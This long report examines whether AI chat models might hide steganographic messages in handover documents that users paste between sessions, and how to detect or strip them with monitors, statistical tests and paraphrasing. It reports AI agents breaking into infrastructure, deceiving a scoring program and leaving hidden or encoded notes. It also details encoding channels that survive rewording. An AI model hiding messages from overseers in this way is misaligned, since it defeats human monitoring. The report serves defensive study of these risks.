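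The incident may also exaggerate how likely models are to behave this way in ordinary chat sessions. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI measured break-ins, not messages, but the result shows that the setting can strongly affect what a model does.

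### No confirmed case with a human carrier

The known cases differ in whether anyone asked for the messages, how visible they were and who carried them.

| Case | Asked for? | Hidden or open? | Carried by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4's notes, 2025 | No, though most scenarios pushed the model hard towards a goal | Described as hidden | No |
| OpenAI agents' message board, July 2026 | No | Mostly readable, with encoded files | No |
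| Training experiments by Mathew and colleagues | No | Hidden | No |
| Lopez's chatbot personas, 2025 | Often unclear | Visible ciphers and symbols | Yes |
| Fable's and Astra's pictures, 2026 | Yes | Hidden | Researchers passed on screenshots |

None of them is a confirmed case in which an instance, unasked, hid a message in text that a person then carried to another session. The closest are the base64 exchanges that Lopez found. Users carried those messages, but anyone could see that they were encoded.

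The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because a well-hidden message would be hard to find and few users would think to look. If a current chat model deliberately planned a hidden message, it might reveal the plan in its chain of thought, where somebody could read it. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident were "highly explicit" in their chain of thought about their attempts to deceive the scoring program. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But if training had only made certain wording more likely, a model's reasoning might contain no plan.

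## Detecting hidden content by reading the text

If a model's reasoning doesn't reveal a hidden message, someone would have to find it in the document. The user could read the document closely, run a program on it, or ask another model whether it looks suspicious. Most of these checks depend on some idea of how the document would have looked without the message, which is hard to know when a model wrote it.

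### What people notice

Researchers have often asked people to judge text that carries a hidden message, but they usually ask whether the text reads well, not whether it hides anything. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019) describes a typical test. Paid workers read the start of a news article and one further sentence, then said whether that sentence was a likely continuation. The sentence came either from the real article or from a program that hid a message in it. The workers judged each sentence alone, because a real reader would have no clean version to compare it with. The researchers discarded answers from people who failed attention checks or hurried, so the remaining workers probably read more carefully than a user who skims a handover document.

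*Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (2020) reports a similar test with 100 news articles. People accepted the real next sentence 67 percent of the time and a sentence with a payload 51 percent of the time. If we count each rejection as an alarm, they caught 49 percent of the sentences with payloads and wrongly flagged 33 percent of the real ones.

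Even this small difference may have had little to do with the payloads. People mostly rejected the payload sentences because of factual errors, which language models of that time often made. The innocent sentences came from journalists, so the test partly measured whether people could tell a machine's writing from a person's. The user with the budgeting tool already knows a machine wrote the handover document.

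The field has no standard way to run such tests. *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems* (2022) criticizes the lack of a shared definition of what it means for hidden text to go unnoticed, and notes that some researchers simply ask whether a human wrote the text. In *TI-StegoAlign* (2026), ten people rated texts with payloads for fluency, coherence and closeness in meaning to a reference text. High ratings show that the cover text serves its apparent purpose, but not whether a reader looking for a payload would find one.

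Unlike these raters, a user knows the project, and might well object if a payload forced the model to invent an open problem or describe a feature the budgeting tool doesn't have. But that knowledge doesn't help the user detect a payload hidden in the choice between synonyms, such as "also" and "in addition".

### What a program can check

A program can list every character in a document by its number, which exposes invisible characters that survive copying and pasting, as well as look-alikes such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a". This check needs no sample of normal documents for comparison, because English notes about a budgeting tool have little reason to contain either. Invisible characters do have some innocent uses. Certain emoji are made of several characters joined by an invisible one, and Persian uses an invisible character to control how letters join.

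A program can also search for patterns in the visible text, such as words spelled out by the first letters of headings, but it only finds the kinds of pattern somebody thought to include. Tailor and colleagues, whose first search missed hundreds of payloads, warn that a failed search doesn't prove a text contains no hidden message. Their search was also easier than a user's would be, because their program already had the hidden phrase and only needed to check whether some pattern produced it.

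The program and the models also missed different phrases. In 168 of the study's 7,200 texts, the program could reconstruct a phrase that the receiving model failed to recover. Under the two rules that used the first letters of sentences, the models recovered 294 phrases from texts in which the letters were not all in the right places. A thorough user would therefore need to check texts with both a program and a model.

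Statistical tests are more general because they look for unusual wording, so nobody needs to know the code. In the earlier example, a model wrote "in addition" in one of every ten places where "also" would do, and a sender used it in half of them. If each document has ten such places, a program that flags documents with "in addition" in at least five of them will flag about 62 percent of the sender's documents and about one innocent document in 600.

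These figures depend on knowing the innocent rate. If the user asked for a formal tone, or the company has updated the model, the innocent rate might be three in ten. The same rule would then flag 15 percent of innocent documents. If the innocent rate were five in ten, the same as the sender's rate, counting these phrases couldn't separate the sender's documents from everybody else's.

### Finding text that is known to be clean

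Estimating the innocent rate requires a sample of documents that carry no payload. Anwar and colleagues argue that this requirement is circular for a model's reasoning, because a researcher can't collect clean examples without first being able to tell which ones are clean, which is the problem the test was supposed to solve.

The same difficulty applies to handover documents. The obvious sample for comparison is a large number of other documents from the same model, but if the model hides payloads in those too, the test will treat the payloads as part of its normal style. The test could detect a change in how the model writes, but it would miss a habit the model has had since its release. Documents that people wrote before chatbots existed contain no payloads from a model, but they differ from a model's writing in so many other ways that the test would flag nearly every handover document.

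A sample from another model has a similar problem. Anwar and colleagues note that normal reasoning text varies widely with the model and how its developer trained it, so a standard based on one model may not fit another. Normal text also varies with the task. A model may describe a budgeting tool in terse bullet points and a wedding plan in warm paragraphs, so its notes on the budgeting tool would look strange next to a sample of wedding plans.

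In experiments, researchers produce the texts with and without hidden messages themselves, so they can label them and train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell the two kinds apart. In *OD-Stega* (2024), classifiers generally detected texts more easily when the method distorted the wording more to fit a larger payload, though in one case a classifier flagged a text but missed a more distorted one. Nobody has labelled examples of payloads that a chat model hid unasked, so nobody can train a classifier on them.

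Knowing exactly how a model wrote before and after a change would not establish whether its text contains hidden messages either. According to *Now You (Still) See Me*, somebody can train a model to hide secrets while shifting its writing no more than ordinary further training does. Companies routinely give their models further training for harmless reasons, so a measurable change in style shows that the model was changed, but not what the change was.

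One response is to examine the model's internal activity instead of its text. In the same study, researchers trained five models to leak secrets and tried to recover the secrets from this activity as the models wrote. At least one of two detectors flagged every model, although further training could defeat both detectors until the researchers changed the test prompts. This approach needs access to the model's internals, which a user of a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

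### Asking a model whether the text looks suspicious

A user who has another model check the document can also ask it whether anything seems odd. The model will read the whole document, which a user in a hurry may not. It should catch a string of unexplained letters and digits, nonsense words, or sentences as stilted as the ones Gemini wrote when it had to encode one bit in every word.

Reading the text is more likely to reveal a hidden message when the message is longer. *OD-Stega* asked GPT-4 to act as a human reader and say whether a person had probably written each of several hundred texts. GPT-4 was less likely to judge a text human-written as the payloads grew. A sender who needs to hide only a few bits would leave much less to notice.

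A more capable sender is not always harder to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a monitor that saw only the models' actions and output caught Astra more often than it caught the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mainly because Astra usually put confidential figures in conspicuous encoded strings, while Sol used subtler steganography. In Zolkowski and colleagues' experiments, the monitors also caught the leading models of mid-2025 unless those models had extra help.

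Such checks also rely on how odd the text seems, which is a poor guide to hidden content. Using a model for the check still requires a sample of the sender's writing known to contain no hidden messages. The model compares the document with its training data, and nobody has checked whether that data resembles what this sender normally writes.

The user can get a more definite answer by asking the model for something specific, such as the first letter of every heading and every sentence. But this check will miss any pattern the user didn't think to ask about.

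### Strange wording in chains of thought

The best-known examples of odd text from models come from their chains of thought, including the passage from OpenAI's o3 that Anwar and colleagues could not classify as harmless or encoded. Training could produce such passages even if models have no secret language. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) explains that developers train these models to reason by rewarding them for the final answer. If the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the reasoning, the wording can drift into shorthand.

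Schulz treats this kind of drift and steganography as separate problems. Shorthand can be hard to read without being designed to fool anyone. Schulz also cites an experiment in which models did better after writing meaningless filler, apparently because the extra length let them do more computation. A row of dots could therefore help the model that wrote it without containing a message.

Recent models' reasoning seems to be getting somewhat harder to read. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, examined Astra's raw reasoning before the model's release in September 2026. According to the system card, the institute found the reasoning more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It could generally understand the text, but unclear phrases were more common. It expected some of these to make sense to someone who knew the context. Early evidence also suggested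 that the reasoning might become less readable in the later steps of a long task.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the three leading American developers report. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but also says the model is harder to monitor than earlier ones. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

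These reports are difficult to compare because the companies define and measure readability differently. Davies and Bearman propose a common scale from 0, for unintelligible text, to 4, for easily followed text. A model would give the scores after researchers had checked its judgement against people's. Davies and Bearman intend the scale to measure only readability, so a high score would be weak evidence that a text carries no payload. A handover document whose eight sensible headings spelled out a word could score 4.

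Text can also become odder without hiding anything, as far as anyone can tell. Astra's reasoning became more compressed, but OpenAI found no sign that the model could conceal reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text. Like the failed calculations in *NEST*, this finding is less reassuring when the sender already knows its message and only has to hide it.

Readable text can also reveal very little. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question it had to answer. Astra's reasoning described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and dust floating in the air, and it still answered correctly. The description contained no hidden message, but nobody could have learned from it how the model reached the answer.

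The bigger change may be that Astra needs to write less. The institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of those that take people about 4 minutes. It cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If models can plan more without writing, a monitor that checks for strange reasoning will have less text to check.

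### How many alarms would be false

Even a good monitor would produce mostly false alarms if hidden messages were rare. If one pasted document in 100,000 carried a hidden message, a monitor that caught 90 percent of these messages and wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean documents would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each message it caught. These rates are invented, since nobody knows how common hidden messages are or how well a monitor would do on real pastes.

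Out of ten million documents, 100 would then carry a payload, and the monitor would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 99,999 of the 9,999,900 clean documents. That is about 1,100 false alarms for each real one. The probability that a flagged document carries a payload is

(0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0009,

or a little less than one in a thousand.

A user who pasted 200 documents a year would get about two false alarms a year, but would paste a document with a payload only once every 500 years on average. They would probably start ignoring the alarms long before then. Human readers would do far worse, with about 67,000 false alarms for each real one at the rates from the 2020 test of news sentences.

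For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine clean documents in a million. Adding a second monitor with the same error rates would greatly reduce false alarms, to about 12 for each real one, if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. But two models that both flag awkward prose will tend to flag the same clean documents.

The result also depends heavily on how common payloads are. If one document in 100 contained a payload, as might happen when a company investigates a model it has reason to distrust, almost half of the first monitor's alarms would be real. If no chat model hides messages unasked, which is consistent with the lack of any confirmed case, every alarm about an ordinary handover document would be false.

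### Who can see which end

The user can compare the first conversation, the document and what the second session does with it, but has few tools for analysing any of them. An AI company has better tools and many more examples of its own model's writing. But if the user copies the document into another company's model, each company sees only part of what happened.

| Who looks | First session | Document as pasted | Second session |
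|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes, but often without the full reasoning | Yes | Yes, but often without the full reasoning |
| A company that runs only the first session | Yes, with the full reasoning | No | No |
| A company that runs only the second session | No | Yes | Yes, with the full reasoning |
| A company that runs both | Yes, with the full reasoning | Yes | Yes, with the full reasoning |

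How much of a model's reasoning an outsider can see depends on the company. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, according to the companies' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI provided only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. Summaries can also be missing. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80 percent of them were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

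Companies may not examine everything they can see. OpenAI says it monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, such as running programs or browsing, so a chat in which the model only writes a handover document could fall outside the monitoring. A company that ran both sessions would also have to recognize that the text pasted into one came from the other, which would be easy if the user pasted it exactly but harder if they had rewritten it.

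When someone copies a document from one company's model to another's, the first company can examine how its model wrote the document but can't see whether anyone used it. The second company can see whether its model starts doing something the document doesn't explain, but it has no record of the conversation that produced the text. It could buy access to the first company's model and collect samples of its writing for comparison, but it couldn't be sure those samples were free of hidden messages.

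Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning, and some outsiders already get it for short periods. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra before its release and could see the model's reasoning on two of those days. But evaluators work with test conversations, so they might learn that a model tends to hide messages without seeing the document a particular user pasted.

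The two companies could combine their halves by exchanging users' conversations, but many users would object. The user could also send both conversations to one of the companies, but would first need a reason to suspect the document.

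## Rewording the text before it is passed on

Rewording, or paraphrasing, changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. If the wording carries a payload, rewording destroys much of it, even if nobody learns it was there. Anyone can reword a document without suspecting a payload, whereas a user needs some reason for suspicion before handing two conversations to a company. Rewording also can't raise a false alarm, because it doesn't involve judging whether the document contains a payload.

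### How much of a payload survives

A paraphraser remakes the sender's choices, such as whether to write "also" or "in addition", without regard to what they encoded. Some of the new choices will match the old ones by chance, so the payload doesn't disappear all at once.

Suppose each two-way choice in a document carries one bit, and a paraphraser redraws each choice with probability q by, in effect, tossing a coin. Half of the redrawn choices come out as they were, so each bit flips with probability q/2. The information that each choice still carries is

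1 − H(q/2), where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

H is the binary entropy. Here it measures how unsure the receiver must be about whether a given bit has flipped.

| Chance that a choice is redrawn (q) | Chance that its bit flips | Bits kept per choice | Bits kept in 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.71 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.53 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.19 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.03 | 3 |
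| 1.0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Redrawing half of the choices destroys about four fifths of the information, because the receiver can't tell which choices were redrawn. Light editing is a poor defence, as the first row shows for a user who changes one choice in twenty. The last column gives the most information a sender could get through with ideal error correction over a long text, and less would get through in a short one.

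Rewording a text twice helps if the second pass redraws choices that the first one left alone. If each pass independently redraws each choice with probability q = 0.5, a choice can still carry about 0.05 bits after two passes, compared with 0.19 after one. But the same model may well leave the same phrases alone both times, in which case the second pass adds little.

The formula also shows that changing the words isn't enough. If a paraphraser turned every "also" into "too" and every "in addition" into "as well", none of the original phrases would be left, but a receiver who worked out the substitution could still read every bit. A paraphraser that always wrote "also" in place of either phrase would remove every bit, even though some of the text would stay the same. The new wording should therefore depend on the meaning of the text and the paraphraser's habits, and as little as possible on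 the old wording.

### The first measurements

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) proposed paraphrasing as a defence and measured how well it worked. Their main concern was encoded reasoning, in which a model hides steps of its thinking in the text it writes and uses them later in the same answer. They also mention hidden communication between instances as a risk.

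Researchers first showed that encoded reasoning is possible by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 2,000 examples to agree with a user's politics. The user gave only a birth year and said whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to work out which election they meant before it could guess their side. When the model answered directly, it agreed with the user 54 percent of the time. When it learned to open with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for an election year, it agreed 80 percent of the time. Opening with one of those sentences at random didn't help, so the choice of sentence must have carried the information, about four bits. The code was hard to learn even with this training, and the model failed to use it accurately in two of six runs.

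To test paraphrasing as a defence, researchers gave an encoder model a request and a random string of bits, which it hid in its answer. Another model paraphrased the answer. A decoder that knew the hiding scheme then tried to recover the bits, and a judge model scored the answer's quality before and after paraphrasing. The researchers ran the test on 256 general requests and 254 mathematics questions, with six hiding schemes.

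Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase the text, while most of the encoders used GPT-4, a stronger model. They chose a weaker paraphraser because a model that can read the hidden message might preserve it. They wanted one that could rewrite the text but was too weak to understand the code.

Several schemes could hide multiple bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the two schemes that hurt quality most carried more than 1 bit. A scheme that hid four bits in the choice among 16 opening sentences kept less than one.

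These figures are averages, and the way Roger and Greenblatt calculated them matters. They counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message and treated every other case as complete noise. If a message has n bits and arrives whole with frequency f, the channel then carries

C = n − H(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1)

bits per answer, which is close to fn when n is large. For a 30-bit message, an average of 2 bits means that about 8 percent of the messages arrived whole. So "2 bits" can describe a channel that usually delivers nothing and occasionally delivers everything. The method ignores partly correct messages, which makes it an underestimate, but two other ways of estimating the capacity gave similar results.

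A kilobyte is about a thousand characters, or roughly 170 English words. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a reworded two-kilobyte prompt would still carry about 6 bits, enough to pick one of 64 messages that both sides had agreed on beforehand. If the budgeting tool's handover document runs to six kilobytes, it would carry about 18 bits. That is too little for a detailed plan, but a signal to wait or to proceed needs only one bit, so paraphrasing would restrict senders to short messages without reliably stopping them.

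For two chat sessions, 3 bits per kilobyte is probably too high, because the encoders and decoders in the experiment were programs that shared their scheme and settings in advance, and people had tuned them. But Roger and Greenblatt point out that future models with long training might find codes that people wouldn't think of, perhaps based on irregularities of language that are hard to describe. They also left out attempts to manipulate the paraphraser, because they assumed developers could train it to resist them. A user who asks an ordinary chatbot to reword a document can't assume it has had that training.

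### What paraphrasing costs and where it fails

On the mathematics questions, paraphrasing hardly affected quality. The best version, which gave the paraphraser the question as well as the answer and told it to keep only what was relevant, kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the general requests, where tone and phrasing matter more, the judge's preference for the models' answers fell by 8 percent. In October 2023, rewording added about 5 percent to the price of a GPT-4 answer and about 50 percent to the waiting time. Those prices are out of date, but rewording probably still adds much less to the price than to the wait, because a small model is cheap and the user has to wait for a second answer.

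Some content is hard to reword because the paraphraser can't replace it. If a text explains an idea with an unusual example, a weak paraphraser may be unable to think of another that works as well. If the text contains a large prime number for use in cryptography, the paraphraser may suspect the number but be unable to produce another. In computer code, the order of two steps might be arbitrary or essential, and telling which can require thorough knowledge of the program.

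The handover document for the budgeting tool contains many file names, commands and sums of money, and perhaps a few lines of code. A paraphraser that changed any of these would break the project. The user could check most of them against the tool itself, so a sender has less freedom to hide a message in them than in the prose. Names the sender invents are an exception, since it could have called a new file almost anything.

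Roger and Greenblatt also suggest penalising text that looks hard to paraphrase. For instance, an evaluator could object when a writer uses an obscure example instead of the standard one. In their tests, a check for suspicious content exposed the crudest high-capacity scheme, and a version adapted to avoid the check got only about 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser.

### Rewording as a test of the model

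Paraphrasing can also show whether a model relies on hidden content. If a model has encoded something useful in its wording, the text should become less useful when reworded. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues found that models solved mathematics and logic problems about as well with reworded reasoning as with their original reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt took this as a sign that those models weren't encoding anything.

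The models of that time had not gone through the long reinforcement learning that later produced reasoning models. Such training might teach a model to use a private code, so Roger ran a larger test in 2025 on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes the experiment.

An obvious method is to reword each paragraph of the model's reasoning as it writes, before it can use the hidden content in the next one. The results were hard to interpret because the interruptions themselves made the model perform worse. Asking it to divide its thoughts into blocks, without rewording them, cut its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems by 7 percent.

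Roger used training instead. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 scratchpads in which the model had reasoned to a correct answer on a mathematics problem. The paraphraser followed rules that made the style more uniform, and some randomness in its output made it less likely to keep the original phrasing. Roger then trained two copies of the base model, which had not yet been taught to reason this way by reinforcement learning, one on the original scratchpads and the other on the paraphrased ones.

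If the original wording had encoded steps that the answers depended on, the second copy should have learned to imitate reasoning without those steps and been less accurate. But the two copies scored nearly the same on the same problems. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning played no significant part in how this model did mathematics.

Several further tests support that reading, though not all of them are clear:

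- Training weaker base models on the scratchpads gave much lower scores, but again the original and reworded versions led to similar results.
- A rougher paraphrase, which handled each scratchpad in pieces and left the style less consistent, did somewhat worse, especially with small models. An inconsistent style is harder to learn, so this need not mean that the rewording had removed a code.
- Deleting 5 percent of the words at random lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20 percent lowered it a lot. The loss was about the same for the original and the reworded scratchpads. A fragile code could explain the loss, but so could the difficulty of learning from damaged text.
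- Models trained to write nothing, or to count from 1 to 3,000, before they answered did poorly. The reasoning was therefore doing real work, and the model needed more than extra time to compute.

### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to the system card, Anthropic used 11,000 mathematics transcripts and a newer paraphraser based on Claude Sonnet 4, then compared the two trained models on the 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Their scores were again very similar. Anthropic tested a version of Opus 4.6 from late in training, but expected the same result from the finished model because encoded reasoning would probably develop gradually.

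The new paraphraser's instructions made it copy long stretches of text less often than the old one did. This matters because any copied stretch keeps all of its hidden content. Some of the reworded scratchpads in the 2025 experiment must have been closer to the originals than Roger wanted.

Anthropic included the test again in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model. *Section 4b*, part of an unofficial online summary of that card, reports that the two versions again did almost equally well, with about 86 percent of the problems solved. These results may not hold for later models. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning text, a skill a model would need to hide something there.

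All of these tests check whether the text a model writes for its own use while solving mathematics problems contains a code that raises its average score. If a model slipped a short note for other instances into one transcript in a thousand, the tests would miss it, because the note would be unrelated to the mathematics and removing it would not change the scores.

In a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, Anthropic nevertheless infers from the scratchpad results that the model probably doesn't put encoded content in its ordinary output either, though it says it expects this "without direct evidence". It then judges that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be able to pass complex plans to other instances through hidden messages that carry a lot of information. It adds that this probably also applies when one instance hands over to another within what looks to the user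 like a single session, such as when the product compresses a long conversation into a summary.

That is the automated equivalent of a handover document, so the judgement is directly relevant. But it covers only complex plans and high-capacity codes, not the few bits that Roger and Greenblatt found could survive paraphrasing. The evidence for it is also indirect, because a code that doesn't help a model do mathematics might still help it signal.

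### Two ways to miss a code

Anwar and colleagues argue that finding no difference between the two trained models is hard to interpret. The paraphraser may have kept the code. Researchers have built codes that survive paraphrasing, and if a model used one, both sets of scratchpads would contain it and both trained models would benefit equally.

The other possibility is that the base model never learned the code. The original model might have learned it over a long period of reinforcement learning, and ten thousand examples may be too few to teach it to another model. The copy trained on the original scratchpads would then be unable to use the encoded steps, so it would score the same as the copy trained without them, even though the original model relied on the code.

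A difference between the scores would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have dropped an ordinary step of the argument by mistake or written in a style that was harder for the base model to imitate. Roger had already raised several of these problems and designed the paraphrasing rules to reduce them.

If the trained copies do well, the second possibility seems less troubling than the first. A copy that can't use the hidden steps but still solves most of the problems shows that the visible reasoning is enough to solve them, so even if the original model had a code, it can't have needed it much for those problems. Even perfect accuracy on the reworded scratchpads can't rule out the first possibility, because that depends on how thorough the paraphraser is, which the scores don't measure.

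Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a person who only wants to remove any payload from a document. They don't need to prove that there was one, so they don't need to know whether a third model could have learned the code. But they depend on the paraphraser to disrupt whatever carries the payload.

### When the ideas carry the information

A paraphraser has to preserve the ideas in a text, which limits what hidden information it can remove. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that information carried by the kind of ideas in a text survives rewording better than information carried by its words. Information carried by the order of ideas probably does too.

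They then tried a better paraphraser. An ordinary one is told to reword each step of a chain of thought and keep the meaning. Theirs was also told what kind of idea was carrying the bits, and to remove or flatten it and leave everything else as it was. They tested it on 198 difficult science questions with three openly available models, each of which acted as sender, paraphraser and receiver in turn.

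| Model | Messages recovered after ordinary rewording | Messages recovered after targeted rewording | Wrong bits after targeted rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.0% | 40.9% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 91.9% | 20.2% | 35.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89.4% | 19.7% | 37.4% |

Targeted rewording cut the share of messages that arrived whole by 58 to 72 percentage points. The 20 to 40 percent that still arrived whole is well above chance, since the messages averaged only four or five bits and a guess would be right roughly 5 percent of the time. If errors were equally likely to affect zeros and ones, the formula for redrawn choices would give 0.05 to 0.16 bits of surviving information per choice. Flattening an idea mostly turns ones into zeros, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

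Zhou and May tested the targeted paraphraser against only one kind of idea and on one set of questions. It had also been told what to look for, an advantage a user lacks. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to make hidden content usable by an outside reader instead of deleting it.

The same experiments suggest that ordinary rewording can fail to remove even messages hidden in the wording. On the science questions, between 76 and 90 percent of the messages carried by set phrases survived an ordinary paraphrase intact. This looks much worse than the 2023 result, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the models, the length of the messages and the instructions to the paraphraser. Still, the comparison shows that the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte doesn't apply to paraphrasing in general. A model told to use "different words" may change most of the word choices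 that carry the message, or very few of them.

The choice of paraphraser also had a large and unpredictable effect. When Zhou and May had MiMo reword the other models' solutions to mathematics problems, the share of messages recovered fell by 38 percentage points for DeepSeek's texts but rose by 29 for Qwen's. Replacing the receiver with MiMo made much less difference. So a paraphraser from another company may be better or worse at removing hidden messages than the model that wrote the text, and a user has no easy way to find out which.

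### Rewording a handover document

These experiments used chatbot answers and chains of thought, not prompts that people carried from one session to another. The advice below for a user with a handover document, including what it says about the drawbacks of rewording, is therefore inferred from them. There are three practical ways to reword the document, and they differ mainly in how much work the user has to do.

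The most thorough method is for the user to restate the document in their own words, ideally by reading it, putting it away and writing down what the next session needs to know. Someone who rewrites with the original in view will tend to follow it sentence by sentence and keep many of its phrases, so q is low. Writing from memory redraws nearly all the wording, and probably the order and selection of points, so it also disturbs payloads that an ordinary paraphraser would preserve. The user has to understand the document to do this, which makes them more likely to notice an instruction they disagree with.

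Rewording loses detail. A user who spent an afternoon on the budgeting tool will remember that it should import bank statements, but perhaps not that the first session tried one way of reading dates and abandoned it for a good reason. The second session may then repeat the mistake. File names, figures and commands still have to come from the original text or, better, from the project itself, because a name copied from the tool's own folder is one the tool uses. Rewording a few hundred words might take a quarter of an hour, but few people would reword ten pages.

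A different model can reword the text in less than a minute. Roger and Greenblatt's results suggest some ways to do this well. The user can tell the model what the document is for and ask it to keep only what the next session needs, so that it can drop everything else. The user can also ask it to rewrite the text in a plain, standard style, not just replace words. If the model works in a fresh conversation, with no memory of earlier ones, it has less in common with the original writer.

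A smaller model from another company is probably the best choice because it should be less likely to recognise a code and have less reason to protect one. But it will understand the project less well. It might merge two open problems that sound alike, or turn "don't change the date format until the import works" into a general warning about dates. The user should check that the reworded text means the same as the original, which takes some of the time the method was supposed to save.

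The reworded document is also written by a model, so it could in principle contain a hidden message of its own. This seems a smaller worry than the original one, because the paraphraser has no information about the first conversation beyond what is in the document. But the user still has to trust a model, now the paraphraser instead of the first one.

The third way is to stop passing free prose at all. The user makes a short form and takes from the first session only what fits in it. For the budgeting tool, the form could ask for:

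- the goal, in one sentence
- the features that work
- the open problems, in alphabetical order
- the files the next session will need
- the decisions it should not reopen

A form removes choices, while paraphrasing only replaces them with new ones. Putting five problems in alphabetical order removes all of the nearly seven bits that their order could carry, whereas a paraphraser would probably leave the order alone. Fields with fixed answers limit the message further. If the first session may only mark each of the five problems "open" or "solved", it can send no more than five bits, and to use them for anything else it would have to give a false report about the tool. The user can check such a report, but can rarely check a choice between synonyms.

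The form loses everything the user didn't think to ask for. Alphabetical order hides which problem is most urgent, although the user can add that themselves. The form also has no place for a hunch about where a bug comes from, or for the fact that two of the problems have the same cause, and remarks like these often justify the length of a good handover document. Adding a field for "anything else" would let the model include them, but would also let it hide a message in them.

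Users can combine these methods. For example, a user might have another model fill in the form from the handover document, then rewrite the one or two fields that contain prose. This should leave very few choices that depend on the first session's wording, though it might take five minutes and lose some nuance.

How much quality is lost in rewording will depend on the kind of text. A handover document mostly conveys facts, so it should behave more like the mathematics answers, which lost almost nothing, than like the general requests. A prompt that somebody has refined over many attempts may work because of its exact phrasing, so rewording could undo the refinement.

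Rewording most pasted documents probably isn't worth even a small loss of quality, since there is no confirmed case of a chat model hiding a message in one without being asked. But when the second session can do something hard to undo, such as move money or run programs on a company's servers, using a form with checkable fields is a sensible habit even for someone who thinks hidden messages are unlikely. The form also makes ordinary mistakes and buried instructions easier to see.

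Whichever method they use, users should keep the original document, because rewording destroys the evidence of a hidden message along with the message itself. If the first session later gives them a reason to be suspicious, they will need the original wording to check whether another reader would have found something in it.

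## Comparing what different readers do with the same text

A user who keeps the original handover document can also test it by giving it to several readers and comparing what each does. Anwar and colleagues turned this idea into a method of looking for a message's effect on the receiver, so it doesn't need a sample of clean documents.

An honest handover document also changes what the next session does, so watching the receiver alone wouldn't be enough to detect a hidden message. The researchers therefore give the same text to a checker, a trusted model that is about as able as the receiver but doesn't have the code. The document's open content should help both models. If the document helps the receiver much more, hidden content may be the reason.

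### Usable information and the gap

Usable information is the amount by which a text improves a reader's success at a task. It depends on the reader, unlike the number of bits a text carries. Encrypting the handover document doesn't remove any of its information, but it makes the document useless to someone without the key. A document in French has no usable information for a reader who knows only English.

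Let X be what a reader has without the text, Z the text and Y the right answer to the task. U(Y | X) is the best average score that a given kind of reader can reach without the text, and U(Y | X, Z) is the best score with it. The usable information is

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

It can't be negative, because the definition lets a reader ignore a text that only confuses it. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the checker's:

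Δ = I(receiver) − I(checker).

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in the budgeting tool, and both models succeed half the time without the handover document. With it, the receiver succeeds 80 percent of the time and the checker 56 percent. Their gains are 30 and 6 points, so the gap is 24 points. Dividing 24 by the receiver's gain of 30 gives a normalised gap of 0.8, which means the checker couldn't use four fifths of the help the receiver got from the document.

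The normalised gap makes different tasks easier to compare, but it doesn't show the size of the effect. If the receiver gained one point and the checker a fifth of a point, the normalised gap would also be 0.8.

The gap between readers depends on what a message does, not on how long it is. A single bit can produce a large gap if it determines whether the next session proceeds or waits. A long payload that doesn't affect the task produces no gap, so the test would not detect, for instance, a watermark that a company hides in its model's text to show where the text came from.

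### Experiments with a coin

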